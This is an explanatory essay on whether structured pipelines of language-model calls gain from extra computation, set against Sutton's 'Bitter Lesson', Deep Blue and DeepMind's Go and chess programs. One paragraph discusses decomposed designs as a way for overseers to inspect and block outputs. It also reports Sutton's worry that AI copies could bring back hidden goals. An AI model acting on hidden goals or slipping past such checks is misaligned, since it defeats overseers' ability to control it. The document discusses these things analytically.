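# Whether structured AI pipelines can scale with computation

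## The bitter lesson and the case for structured pipelines

A structured AI pipeline completes a task through several bounded calls to a model, usually a large language model, which is a program that generates text. Each call is one request and one reply. Some calls produce candidate answers, others check or revise them, and ordinary code follows explicit rules to decide what runs next. The usual alternative is to give the whole task to one model and let it work until it finishes.

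Engineers build pipelines because they often give better answers than a single call to a model. The debate over whether this advantage will last usually starts from "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay on the history of AI research. Sceptics read the essay as a forecast that pipelines will lose to simpler methods that use more computation. Defenders reply that sampling many answers, checking them and voting on them are such methods.

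### Sutton's essay

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is an essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation win in the long run, and by a large margin. Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. With a fixed amount of computing power, a researcher can improve a system mainly by adding what people know about the problem. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it pull ahead.

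He gives four cases. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining large-scale search with a value function (an estimate of how good a position is) that they learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, starting with a competition in the 1970s. In computer vision, deep neural networks replaced hand-defined features such as edges.

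In each case, Sutton finds that building researchers' knowledge into a system helps at first, but the gains later level off and the built-in knowledge may even hold back further progress. The breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, which relies on search (generating and examining many possibilities) and learning (adjusting the system from data or experience). These are the two methods that in his view seem to scale without limit. He concludes that designers should build in only the means of discovery, and that the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us".

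Sutton argues from selected historical cases. He does not count the cases in which built-in knowledge held up, and he does not estimate how long its early advantage lasts, which is what someone choosing a design today would most want to know. He does not rule out all structure, and he allows that modern vision systems still use convolution (applying one small filter across a whole image). He also grants that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thinks they tend to in practice because time spent on one is not spent on the other and because built-in knowledge complicates a method. The essay does not discuss pipelines of language-model calls, and readers disagree over whether such a pipeline counts as search or as another case of built-in knowledge.

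### One coding task, done two ways

Suppose a programming contest asks for a program that finds the shortest route through a road network, and supplies three sample inputs with the correct outputs. In a small pipeline, code could send the problem to a model twenty times and run each resulting program on the three samples. If none passes all three, the code picks the best few and sends each back to the model with the input it got wrong, asking for a corrected version. The cycle repeats until a program passes or the money runs out.

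Each call in this pipeline receives the problem and sometimes one faulty program, returns one program, and ends. A person chose the rules (twenty samples, three tests, when to stop). The sample tests serve as the verifier, a general term for anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate. The verifier limits how good the pipeline can be, because a program can pass all three sample tests and still fail the contest's hidden tests.

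Real systems follow the same plan on a larger scale. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline called GenCorrect. In each round, it generates up to 200 candidate programs, groups similar ones and submits ten representatives to the contest's evaluator. It then adds the scores and a few of the earlier programs to the prompts for the next round.

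In one long run, the same model receives the problem once. It reasons at length, writes a program, executes it, reads the error and tries again, all in one growing transcript, and it also determines when to stop. A long run may include sampling, testing and revising too. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that o3 often wrote a slow brute-force solution to check the output of its fast one, a habit that emerged from training without a hand-written rule. The two designs therefore differ less in the activities they contain than in what controls those activities and what each call can read. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) defines a thread as a sequence of calls in which each call reads only the task and that thread's own earlier output. One long run is a single thread, while the pipeline above starts with twenty and uses code to compare their results.

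Both designs need a harness, the code that supplies a model with prompts, tools, memory, checks and control flow. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness and traces the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026. An older term is "scaffolding", which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as additional software built around an AI system to help it perform a task. A system can have a harness without being a pipeline, since the harness for a long run can do little more than execute the model's commands and condense the transcript when it grows too long.

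### Training compute and test-time compute

Training compute is the computation a developer uses to set a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation used on one task after training. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gives the usual approximations. For a model with N weights and D tokens of training text, training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and running the model takes about 2N per token.

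Training a model with 10 billion weights on 200 billion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations. Generating a 10,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴, not counting the operations needed to read the prompt. Generating twenty answers instead of one multiplies the computation for the task by twenty, but all twenty together take about one three-millionth of the computation used in training. An engineer who could never afford to train a better model can afford to generate the extra answers. The increase matters more for a company that serves millions of users because, as Villalobos and Atkinson point out, running a model over its lifetime often takes more computation than training it.

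*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes three ways to use test-time compute: parallel scaling (generating many independent answers), sequential scaling (repeatedly improving one answer) and internal scaling (the model itself adjusting how long it reasons). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes test-time scaling as widespread among developers.

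Using more computation is not enough to justify pipelines, because internal scaling can also turn a larger budget into better results within one long run. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave leading models a simple harness and token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size, and let them submit answers repeatedly within a run. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) and TerminalBench (command-line tasks), and less on others. In one condition, the models learned after each submission whether it was correct, which is feedback that few real tasks provide.

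### The interest for AI safety

Some safety researchers favour decomposed designs for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. If each call handles a bounded subtask, no single call needs the whole plan, broad permissions or a long stretch of unsupervised work. The calls pass text or code to one another, and a person or another program can read, test and block it before the next step begins. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) make a related engineering argument that training can almost never guarantee that a model will avoid a given behaviour, but a surrounding system can filter its output. They add that compound systems can also introduce security risks. Competitiveness matters because these benefits depend on developers using such designs, and a developer who gets better results for the same money from one long run has a strong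 commercial reason to choose the long run.

### Three tests of scaling

Zaharia and colleagues illustrate the appeal of pipelines with a hypothetical example. A model solves 30% of contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%, but a system that samples from the model many times and tests each sample might reach 80%. Even if these figures were real, we still wouldn't know whether more samples would raise the 80% further, whether a simpler method could match it with the same computation, or whether the system would keep its advantage once a better model came out. People use "scales" for any of the three, but each needs a separate test.

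The growth test is whether performance keeps rising as the budget grows. GenCorrect did well on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Over five rounds, the larger of the two models Ficek and colleagues tested rose from 343.9 to 502.0 points out of 600. On the twelve problems of a university contest, the same model went from 9.0 solved to 9.6 after two rounds and then stopped improving. They suggest that the evaluator's feedback explains the difference, since the university contest returns only pass or fail while the olympiad gives partial scores.

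More computation can also make results worse. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, ran five cheap models on 100 programming tasks each. Generating two programs and keeping the one that passed more sample tests turned 31 of the 500 outcomes from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. With twice the computation budget, a third program and the same model as judge, accuracy was 8.6 percentage points lower than with a single answer. Much of the loss came from cases where the judge returned no usable choice. When Yang and colleagues replayed the data and kept the first available program in those cases, the loss became a gain of 3.6 points, still smaller than the gain from the two-program method.

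The matched-budget test compares a pipeline with a simpler use of the same budget. A single short answer is the wrong baseline, as a reanalysis by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows. In the debates he examined, five copies of a model each answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Averaged over 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, the debate 71.5%, and a majority vote over the five opening answers 74.7%. The vote was more accurate than the debate and used less computation, because the debate generates the same five answers and then continues.

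That comparison is unusually clean. Other comparisons depend heavily on which resource is measured, because two systems that use the same number of tokens may differ in price, waiting time or calls to outside tools. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi sensibly proposes that comparison with a simpler method that uses no more of the stated resource is enough to refute a claimed advantage, but that supporting the claim requires comparison with a rival that uses at least as much.

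A pipeline passes the better-model test if it keeps its advantage over a simpler method when the same better model runs both. Comparing an old pipeline with a new model does not test this. At the 2024 informatics olympiad, a system that OpenAI built around its o1 model, with a hand-designed division of each problem into subtasks, scored 213 points. OpenAI reported that its later o3 model scored 395.64 on the same problems without that division. This seems to fit Sutton's pattern, although OpenAI still drew 1,024 samples per problem from o3 and submitted 50 of them. The comparison does not show what the old pipeline would have added to o3.

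*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) comes closer to the right experiment. It compares a general agent with one whose harness prescribes how to organise and control play in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games whose rules the player must discover. The specialised harness kept an advantage even with the recent model GPT-5.6 Sol. But Rodionov did not give the two agents equal inference budgets, so extra computation may explain some of the lead.

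A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. The made-up figures in the table below are percentages of tasks solved, and one unit of budget is enough for one short answer from the older model.

| System | Older model, 1 unit | Older model, 10 units | Older model, 100 units | Better model, 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long run | 40 | 50 | 58 | 80 |
| Pipeline A | 40 | 55 | 70 | 81 |
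| Pipeline B | 40 | 46 | 52 | 74 |
| Pipeline C | 40 | 62 | 62 | 86 |

Pipeline A improves with every increase in budget and leads the long run by 12 points at 100 units. With the better model, that lead shrinks to one point, which is roughly what a reader of Sutton would expect. Pipeline B also passes the growth test, but it scores 52 and the long run scores 58 on the same budget. A developer who compared Pipeline B only with a single answer, which scores 40, would report a gain of 12 points.

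Pipeline C gains nothing from the last 90 units, so it fails the growth test, yet at 100 units it beats the long run with either model. But with the older model, the long run is still improving, and another tenfold increase in budget could well take it past C. A result at one budget is therefore weak evidence about the next, which is a good reason to report performance across a wide range of budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues ask evaluators to do.

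## Hand-designed decomposition and general search

Defenders of pipelines accept Sutton's history and claim one of his two winning methods, search, for their own side. Written out, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In the long run, general methods that improve with computation beat methods that rely on built-in knowledge.
2. Search is a general method that improves with computation.
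3. Sampling answers, checking them and orchestrating subtasks are forms of search.
4. Therefore, pipelines built from these operations can benefit from more computation.

This conclusion applies only to the growth test. Sutton's cases can't show whether a pipeline also beats one long run on the same budget, because each compares a general method with one that relies heavily on built-in knowledge, whereas a long run of a trained model is itself a product of learning. A critic who cites Sutton's essay against pipelines has to show that their structure is built-in knowledge, while a defender has to show that it is search.

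### The premises and Sutton's wording

Sutton's essay supports the claim about the long run almost word for word, but the claim depends on the word "ultimately". Michael Nielsen, a self-described non-expert, objects in his notes on the essay that this could mean five years or a hundred, so it gives no guidance to anyone choosing a design for the next decade. Sutton has since limited the claim himself. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Patel asked whether the lesson would still apply once AI systems could do AI research. Sutton called it an empirical observation about seventy years of history that need not hold for the next seventy.

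There is good evidence that search improves with computation, and in chess it predates Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov. *Computer Chess and Search* describes a playoff in which the program Belle beat a rival that examined only selected moves, and calls the result perhaps the best evidence until then that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster.

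Deep Blue's speed did not increase in proportion to its hardware. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) compared 24 of the machine's chess chips with a single chip. The 24 chips were about 18 times faster in quiet positions but only 7 times faster in positions with long forcing sequences. For the full machine of 480 chips, they estimate an efficiency of 8 to 12%, equivalent to roughly 40 to 60 chips running at full efficiency.

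It is harder to say whether sampling and checking count as search, because Sutton's essay never defines the word. Its examples of search come from board games, where the effect of each move is known exactly and the rules determine the winner. Sutton's older essay *Self Verification, The Key to AI* gives the defenders better support. It argues that an AI system can know things only to the extent that it can check them itself, and it connects successful verification with search. A pipeline that samples programs and runs tests on them fits this description well.

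It fits less well where no reliable test exists. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Sutton grants that AI systems can already plan in games and formal mathematics, where the rules fix what each step does. He sees no comparable success where a system must first learn how its world behaves. Some answers are also harder to check than to produce. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and that a new diet takes a moment to propose and years to test.

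Orchestration least qualifies as search. Dividing a task is search only if the system compares several divisions or abandons one that is failing, so an orchestrator that writes one plan and follows it to the end is not searching. Sutton raised a related question with Patel about whether an AI with extra computing power should use it to become more capable or to send out a copy that learns something and reports back. He did not know the answer, and he worried that the returning information could carry viruses or hidden goals.

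Even if all three premises hold, a pipeline that includes search may gain little from it because a fixed step elsewhere limits its success rate. Suppose a pipeline always writes one plan, which is sound 70% of the time, and then samples programs that follow it. Each program is correct 20% of the time if the plan is sound and never if it is unsound, and a perfect test identifies any correct program. With n programs, the chance of success is 0.7 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ), which is 62% for ten programs, 69% for twenty, and never more than 70%.

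If every sample instead starts from its own new plan, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.86ⁿ, or 78% for ten attempts and 95% for twenty. These figures are invented, and they treat attempts as independent and ignore the computation needed to write the extra plans. But any search that never revisits a choice has a ceiling like the one above, because extra computation cannot repair that choice if it is wrong.

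### A workflow as a theory of the task

The opposing reading focuses on the fixed steps. A pipeline might use an "analyst" call to restate every problem, a "planner" call to divide it up, a "programmer" call to write the code and a "reviewer" call to comment on it. The designer chose these roles before seeing any particular problem, probably because an office would divide the work this way. An easy problem still passes through all four calls, and the pipeline can't run an experiment before planning, even when a problem requires one. This is close to what Sutton means by "building in how we think we think", and he would predict that the roles help for a while and then hinder progress.

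In context, "multiple agents" in his list of things not to build in refers to simple ways of representing a world that has other agents in it, so he is not judging teams of models there.

An earlier text, Sutton (2001), is more useful to the critic. It argues that AI has gone astray by neglecting its essential objective of giving systems responsibility for their own decisions and organisation. Sutton writes that better performance is not enough for AI, and that "it matters how the system was made". By that standard, a pipeline whose designer chose every role would fall short even if it had the best scores in the field.

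But in the same passage, Sutton sets aside the question of whether such work is good engineering. A company that wants its contracts read accurately this year could accept all of his criticism and still keep its pipeline until something better came along. When he restated the lesson for Sequoia Capital in 2026, Sutton said that AI does need fancy algorithms, provided that they scale with computation, so his objection is not to complexity itself.

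### Four questions for telling them apart

Sutton gives no test for separating general search from a hand-designed decomposition. Four questions, each close to something he wrote, do most of the work:

- Does the structure have a budget setting, such as the number of samples or the depth of search, that someone can raise without redesigning anything?
- Does it carry over to another domain unchanged?
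- Who chose the subtasks: a person before the task arrived, or the system after reading it?
- Can the system learn to choose differently from its results, without a person rewriting the rules?

A budget setting alone is weak evidence that a system will improve with more computation. Adding rounds to a debate between fixed roles, for example, uses more computation whether or not the debate's answers improve. The questions can also have conflicting answers for a single system, often because it contains both kinds of structure. It then makes more sense to ask the questions about each component separately, as with Deep Blue.

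### Deep Blue's two halves

Deep Blue's designers describe a machine that combined search with hand-designed knowledge more than the one in Sutton's essay. Campbell and colleagues report that it searched an average of 126 million positions per second during its longer searches against Kasparov. Where the search stopped, an evaluation function scored the position by adding up values for about 8,000 patterns on the board. The designers created and tuned most of these patterns and values by hand.

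One pattern that Nielsen picks out concerns rooks. A rook is usually worth more on a column that no pawn blocks. Deep Blue's designers added an exception that gives the rook about half the value of an open column if the blocking pawn may be able to leave the column by capturing an enemy pawn. According to Campbell and colleagues, this detail was critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen concludes that Deep Blue was a hybrid that owed its success as much to chess expertise as to search.

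An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. Before the rematch, which Deep Blue won 3.5–2.5, the team more than doubled the number of chips and raised the number of patterns from about 6,400 to over 8,000. They judged the search good enough and spent the vast majority of their time on the evaluation function. Since both the search and the evaluation function changed, it is unclear from the result how much each contributed, and Campbell and colleagues say that no single factor explains the victory.

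Two other details favour Sutton. The team left the parallel search code largely untouched between the matches, despite its low efficiency, because they had chosen to work on the evaluation function. Sutton complains of exactly this competition for researchers' time. The team also used an automated tool to examine the hand-set values for pawns that shelter the king, and found that they were systematically too low. They raised the values, and some evidence suggests that the machine played better afterwards.

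Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess by playing against itself, would have lost badly to Deep Blue if someone had tried its approach in 1997. He admits he has no evidence for this. His guess seems plausible, and Sutton could accept it because he agrees that built-in knowledge helps at first.

Deep Blue's evaluation function held human knowledge of chess patterns and acted as a verifier, scoring whatever positions the search reached. Faster hardware could therefore deepen the search without anyone rewriting the patterns. A pipeline that samples freely and scores each candidate with hand-written tests is built the same way. The role-based pipeline instead puts human knowledge in the steps themselves, which limits the candidates the system considers.

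### Brooks on where the human work goes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argues that learning systems still rely on human ingenuity, but in a different part of the system. People designed convolution so that a network can recognise an object anywhere in an image, and Brooks thinks that making a network learn this from data would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's architecture, its training procedure and the labels on its training images.

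He gives the example of a driving network that misclassified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. He blames the network's lack of colour constancy, the ability to recognise a surface's colour under different light. In his view, collecting and labelling enough images to teach this ability would build in human knowledge just as surely as writing a colour-processing stage by hand. He wants researchers to count all the resources a solution requires, including human effort.

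Even a pipeline that looks as general as best-of-n, which draws n candidates and returns the one a verifier scores highest, depends on domain knowledge, because someone has to supply the verifier. Wei points out that preparation can make checking much easier, as when the checker of a competition problem has the answer key, but someone has to do that preparation.

Brooks goes too far, though, in treating all relocated effort as equivalent. Convolution is useful for cat photographs, X-rays and road signs, whereas a rule about the colour of stop signs helps only with stop signs. The number of tasks that a piece of human work can serve matters more than whether any human work was involved, and the question about carrying over to another domain is meant to measure this.

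His objections about cost have held up less well. He thought spending by very large companies was an unsustainable way to make systems more intelligent, and he cited computer architects who saw the doubling time for computation on a chip lengthening from one year to twenty. Language models have since improved a great deal through that kind of spending. In 2026, Sutton still assumed a doubling every 18 months, or about a hundredfold increase in ten years, though as a rule of thumb rather than a measurement.

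Sutton lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in, yet he accepts convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which are symmetries. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that ordinary deep learning is nearly hopeless on some problems in lattice field theory (particle physics calculated on a grid) but works once researchers build in the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind replied that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically.

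Rezende's distinction suggests a similar one for pipelines, between requirements that define the task and guesses about method. A sorting program must by definition return its items in order, so a check that enforces this will stay correct whatever model writes the program. An example of a guess is having an analyst restate the problem before a programmer begins, a step that a better model may not need.

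Nielsen adds that Sutton leaves out much of what computers do. Engineers build calculators and operating systems from explicit rules, and in integer factorisation (splitting a whole number into its prime factors) better algorithms have contributed far more than faster chips. Language models now write a good deal of conventional software, which complicates Nielsen's example, but the finished program still runs as ordinary code. Nobody needs to train a network to count votes or run a unit test either, so using explicit rules does not by itself mean that a pipeline conflicts with Sutton's lesson.

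### A router, best-of-n and an orchestrator

A customer-service system with a fixed router sorts each message into billing, technical or legal and sends it to a specialist prompt for that category. It may work very well, but it can't make use of more computation, since each message takes one route and gets one answer. A hospital would need new categories and new prompts to use it. The operator could train the router to sort messages more accurately, but a message that is half billing and half legal would still have to go to one or the other, because a person drew up the list of categories.

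Unlike hand-designed decomposition, best-of-n gives each call the whole task, so nobody has to choose subtasks. The value of n sets the budget, and the procedure applies unchanged to any domain that has a verifier.

An orchestrator that writes its own subtasks falls between hand-designed decomposition and general search. A person decides that a lead model may delegate, and the model decides what to delegate after reading the task. This answers an objection Sutton made in 2026, when he told Sequoia Capital that no one can say in advance what the right abstractions are, because they depend on the agent's world. It also comes closer than the router to his demand that the search for good approximations be "by our methods, not by us". But the designer may have narrowed the model's choices with worked examples in the prompt, and the orchestrator still tries only one division of the task unless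 it compares alternatives. Developers can train it on the outcomes of its divisions or search automatically for a better harness.

| Component | Budget setting | Carries over unchanged | Who chose the parts | Learnable from results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue's search | Yes: time and chips | Basic method to similar games; chips no | Program, under the designers' rules | Not in Deep Blue |
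| Deep Blue's evaluation function | No | No | Designers, with help from grandmasters | Partly: a tool helped adjust some values |
| Convolution in a vision network | In training: more layers and filters | To other images, and to data with similar regularities | Designers chose the operation | The filters, yes; the operation, usually no |
| Fixed router to specialist prompts | No | No | Designer | The sorting, yes; the categories, no |
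| Best-of-n | Yes: n | Yes, given a verifier | No subtasks | The verifier, often |
| Orchestrator that writes its own subtasks | Yes: calls and subtasks | Mostly; tools and prompts may change | Model, after reading the task | Yes, with further training |

### Sutton on language models

Sutton does not take the model inside the pipeline for granted, as the discussion above does. In 2025, he told Patel that it was an open question whether large language models are a case of the bitter lesson, because they use massive computation but also put in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another approach that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken.

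By 2026, he was calling them a positive and a negative example, because absorbing the internet let them scale enormously, but the internet is finite and the world is far larger. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), reported on a lecture he gave that year and described him as a critic who considers large-scale pretraining a "dead end" for superintelligence. Rogers (2026) raises a related doubt, asking why scaling takes more data as well as more computation, and why developers adjust the mix of training data to suit benchmarks.

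Patel suggested that a system could start from a language model and then learn from experience. Sutton conceded that this was possible in principle, but said that in practice starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad". He said this was because people become locked into it, though he called that explanation speculation. His evidence for this pattern comes from the same selected cases as the essay, and the systems he expects to win do not yet exist at the scale he has in mind.

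Sutton's objection to human text does not favour either side of the pipeline debate, since a pipeline and a long run that use the same model rely on the same text. His objection to frozen weights also applies to both, but it reveals a particular inefficiency in search. A pipeline may need a thousand samples to solve a problem. If it is given a similar problem the next day, the model is unchanged, so the pipeline has to repeat most of the search unless the harness has saved something useful. Saved notes would not satisfy Sutton. When his interviewer at Sequoia Capital mentioned memories and learning within a conversation, he answered that the weights never change. AlphaZero avoided much of this repetition by training its network on games it had played using search, so each round of search started from a stronger network.

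## Tree search in board games

AlphaZero is one of several related game-playing programs that DeepMind built between 2015 and 2019. In these programs, a neural network proposes moves and evaluates positions, and a search procedure calls it many times before each move. The programs fit the definition of a structured pipeline, even though each call returns numbers instead of text. Go is also one of Sutton's four cases, and defenders of pipelines have no stronger example than these programs. Whether the programs support their case depends on how the search works and what it requires of the game.

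### One search, step by step

The early programs play Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., *Nature*, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which has the simplest search of the Go programs. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. Earlier versions used a policy network to propose moves and a separate value network to score positions.

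Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue. It builds a tree in which the current position is the root and each branch is a move leading to a new position. The tree grows one position at a time, in a cycle of four steps:

1. Select: starting at the root, the program follows the most promising branch at each position until it reaches one that it has not yet evaluated.
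2. Expand: it adds a branch for each legal move from that position.
3. Evaluate: the network gives the position a value and gives each new branch a probability.
4. Back up: the program returns along the path to the root, adding one visit to each branch and including the new value in that branch's average.

Each cycle is one simulation. After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. A move gets many visits only if it still looks good after the program has examined the replies to it, so a high count is better evidence of a good move than a single high value. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

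The selection step has to divide simulations between moves that have done well so far and moves that the search has hardly examined. AlphaGo Zero uses a variant of a rule called PUCT. In position s, it selects the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

- Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that the search has evaluated after move a.
- P(s, a) is the probability that the network gave to move a before the search began.
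- N(s, a) is the number of times the search has selected move a in position s.
- Σ N(s, b) is the sum of these visit counts over all legal moves b.
- c is a constant that sets how strongly the rule favours moves with few visits.

The first term favors moves that have led to good results, and the rest is a bonus for moves to which the network assigns a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. In the invented example below, values run from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and c is 1. The three moves have 16 visits in total, so the square root is 4.

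| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 × 4 / 11 = 0.22 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.30 × 4 / 6 = 0.20 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 × 4 / 2 = 0.20 | 0.60 |

The search selects B, although the network gave A twice the probability. Suppose the new position gets a low value of 0.25. B's average falls to (5 × 0.55 + 0.25) / 6 = 0.50 and its visit count rises to 6. On the next simulation, A scores 0.72 and B scores 0.68, so the search goes back to A. C's bonus grows with every visit to A or B, so a poor start delays a move but doesn't rule it out. If the averages of A and B stay at 0.50, C gets its second visit after about 30 simulations.

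### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The AlphaGo that defeated the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 depended on human knowledge. Its policy network first learned to predict experts' moves. Google DeepMind (2017) says that versions before AlphaGo Zero trained on thousands of amateur and professional games. Programmers also supplied features, descriptions of the board that they thought would be useful. To score a position, the program combined its value network with rollouts, in which a fast, simple policy played the game to its end. A similar version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

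AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, hand-made features and rollouts. It started from random weights and learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It ran on 4 of Google's specialised chips, compared with 48 for the older version.

AlphaGo Master is a better test of the human material because it used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but kept the human games, features and rollouts. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. Silver and colleagues also trained a copy of the network on human games alone. This copy was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours of starting to learn. The result roughly fits Sutton's essay, since the human games helped at first and then held the program back.

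People still designed much of AlphaGo, as Brooks would point out. With the search unchanged, a better type of network raised its rating by over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. The designers also built in the exact rules of Go, a network shaped to the board's grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value.

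AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) calls the algorithm fully generic. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then the strongest conventional chess program, while examining about 80,000 positions per second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. A good network made each position in the search far more useful. The method carries over to a new game, but training has to start again because, as the reinforcement learning and games textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

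MuZero went further by searching without the game's rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes a network that converts the position into an internal state and predicts how that state will change after each move. The search then explores these predicted states. MuZero was superhuman at all three board games and achieved the best results yet on a collection of Atari games. It still needed a real game during training that carried out its moves and provided the result.

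By then, DeepMind had removed every ingredient that Sutton would call built-in knowledge of how to play, and the tree search was still there.

### The same network with and without search

Silver and colleagues also measured how much the search contributes. They entered AlphaGo Zero's network in a tournament without search, so that it always played its most probable move, and it reached an Elo rating of 3,055. The same network with search and 5 seconds per move reached 5,185. The network alone would almost never beat the version with search, although the gap of 2,130 points is too large to convert into a meaningful winning percentage.

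One of the two players evaluated the network once per move and the other evaluated it thousands of times, so the result doesn't show whether a larger network could have used the extra computation better. Andy Jones later measured how far additional training can replace search in the board game Hex.

Without search, the newer network came within 89 points of the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which had searched using 176 graphics processors. In two years, training had nearly made up for all of the older program's search. Search still added over 2,000 points to the newer network, however, so comparing only those two programs could wrongly suggest that search was no longer worth the computation.

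### Expert iteration

Even when AlphaGo Zero's network plays without search, its strength comes from the searches used to train it. Its training follows a loop called expert iteration, a name from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). The program plays against itself, running a full search before each move. For every position, it records how the search divided its visits among the moves and which side won the game. Training then adjusts the network to predict both, and the improved network guides the search in the next round of games.

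For each recorded position, training reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large weights

Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the value the network predicted. π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gave that move. The middle term is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares.

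Suppose that after 1,600 simulations, moves A, B and C from the earlier example have 400, 1,120 and 80 visits, or 25%, 70% and 5% of the total. The network had given them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, so the middle part of the loss, the cross-entropy, is 1.09. If the network learned to match the visit shares exactly, this would fall to 0.75. The next search from a similar position would then favour B from the start, and could use its simulations on continuations that the last search never reached.

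The loop depends on the search usually finding better moves than the network alone, since otherwise the network would be learning from its own mistakes. AlphaGo Zero had some protection against this. A new network took over the self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network, and random noise added to the network's move probabilities made the search try moves that the network had rated as unlikely. Silver and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier Atari project, in which a network learned to imitate a tree search but the search never used the network, so the search did not improve.

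It also takes a lot of computation. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games, or roughly 1.6 trillion simulations if a game lasts about 200 moves. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics, later used a similar loop.

### Chess without search

If a network can learn what a search finds, search may be necessary only during training. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested this in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move, producing 15.3 billion scores. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the scores. To choose a move, the program scores each legal move with the network and plays the one with the highest score, without considering any replies.

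It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs there was 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: people may resign lost positions that a program would play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish tactical errors more severely. The player also used some search. When its top five moves all seemed to be winning, it sometimes failed to settle on one way to win, so Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to confirm the win and pick the move.

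They also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. The table gives some of the Elo ratings.

| Network | Most probable move | Best-scored move, no replies considered | Tree search, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million weights | – | 2299 | – |

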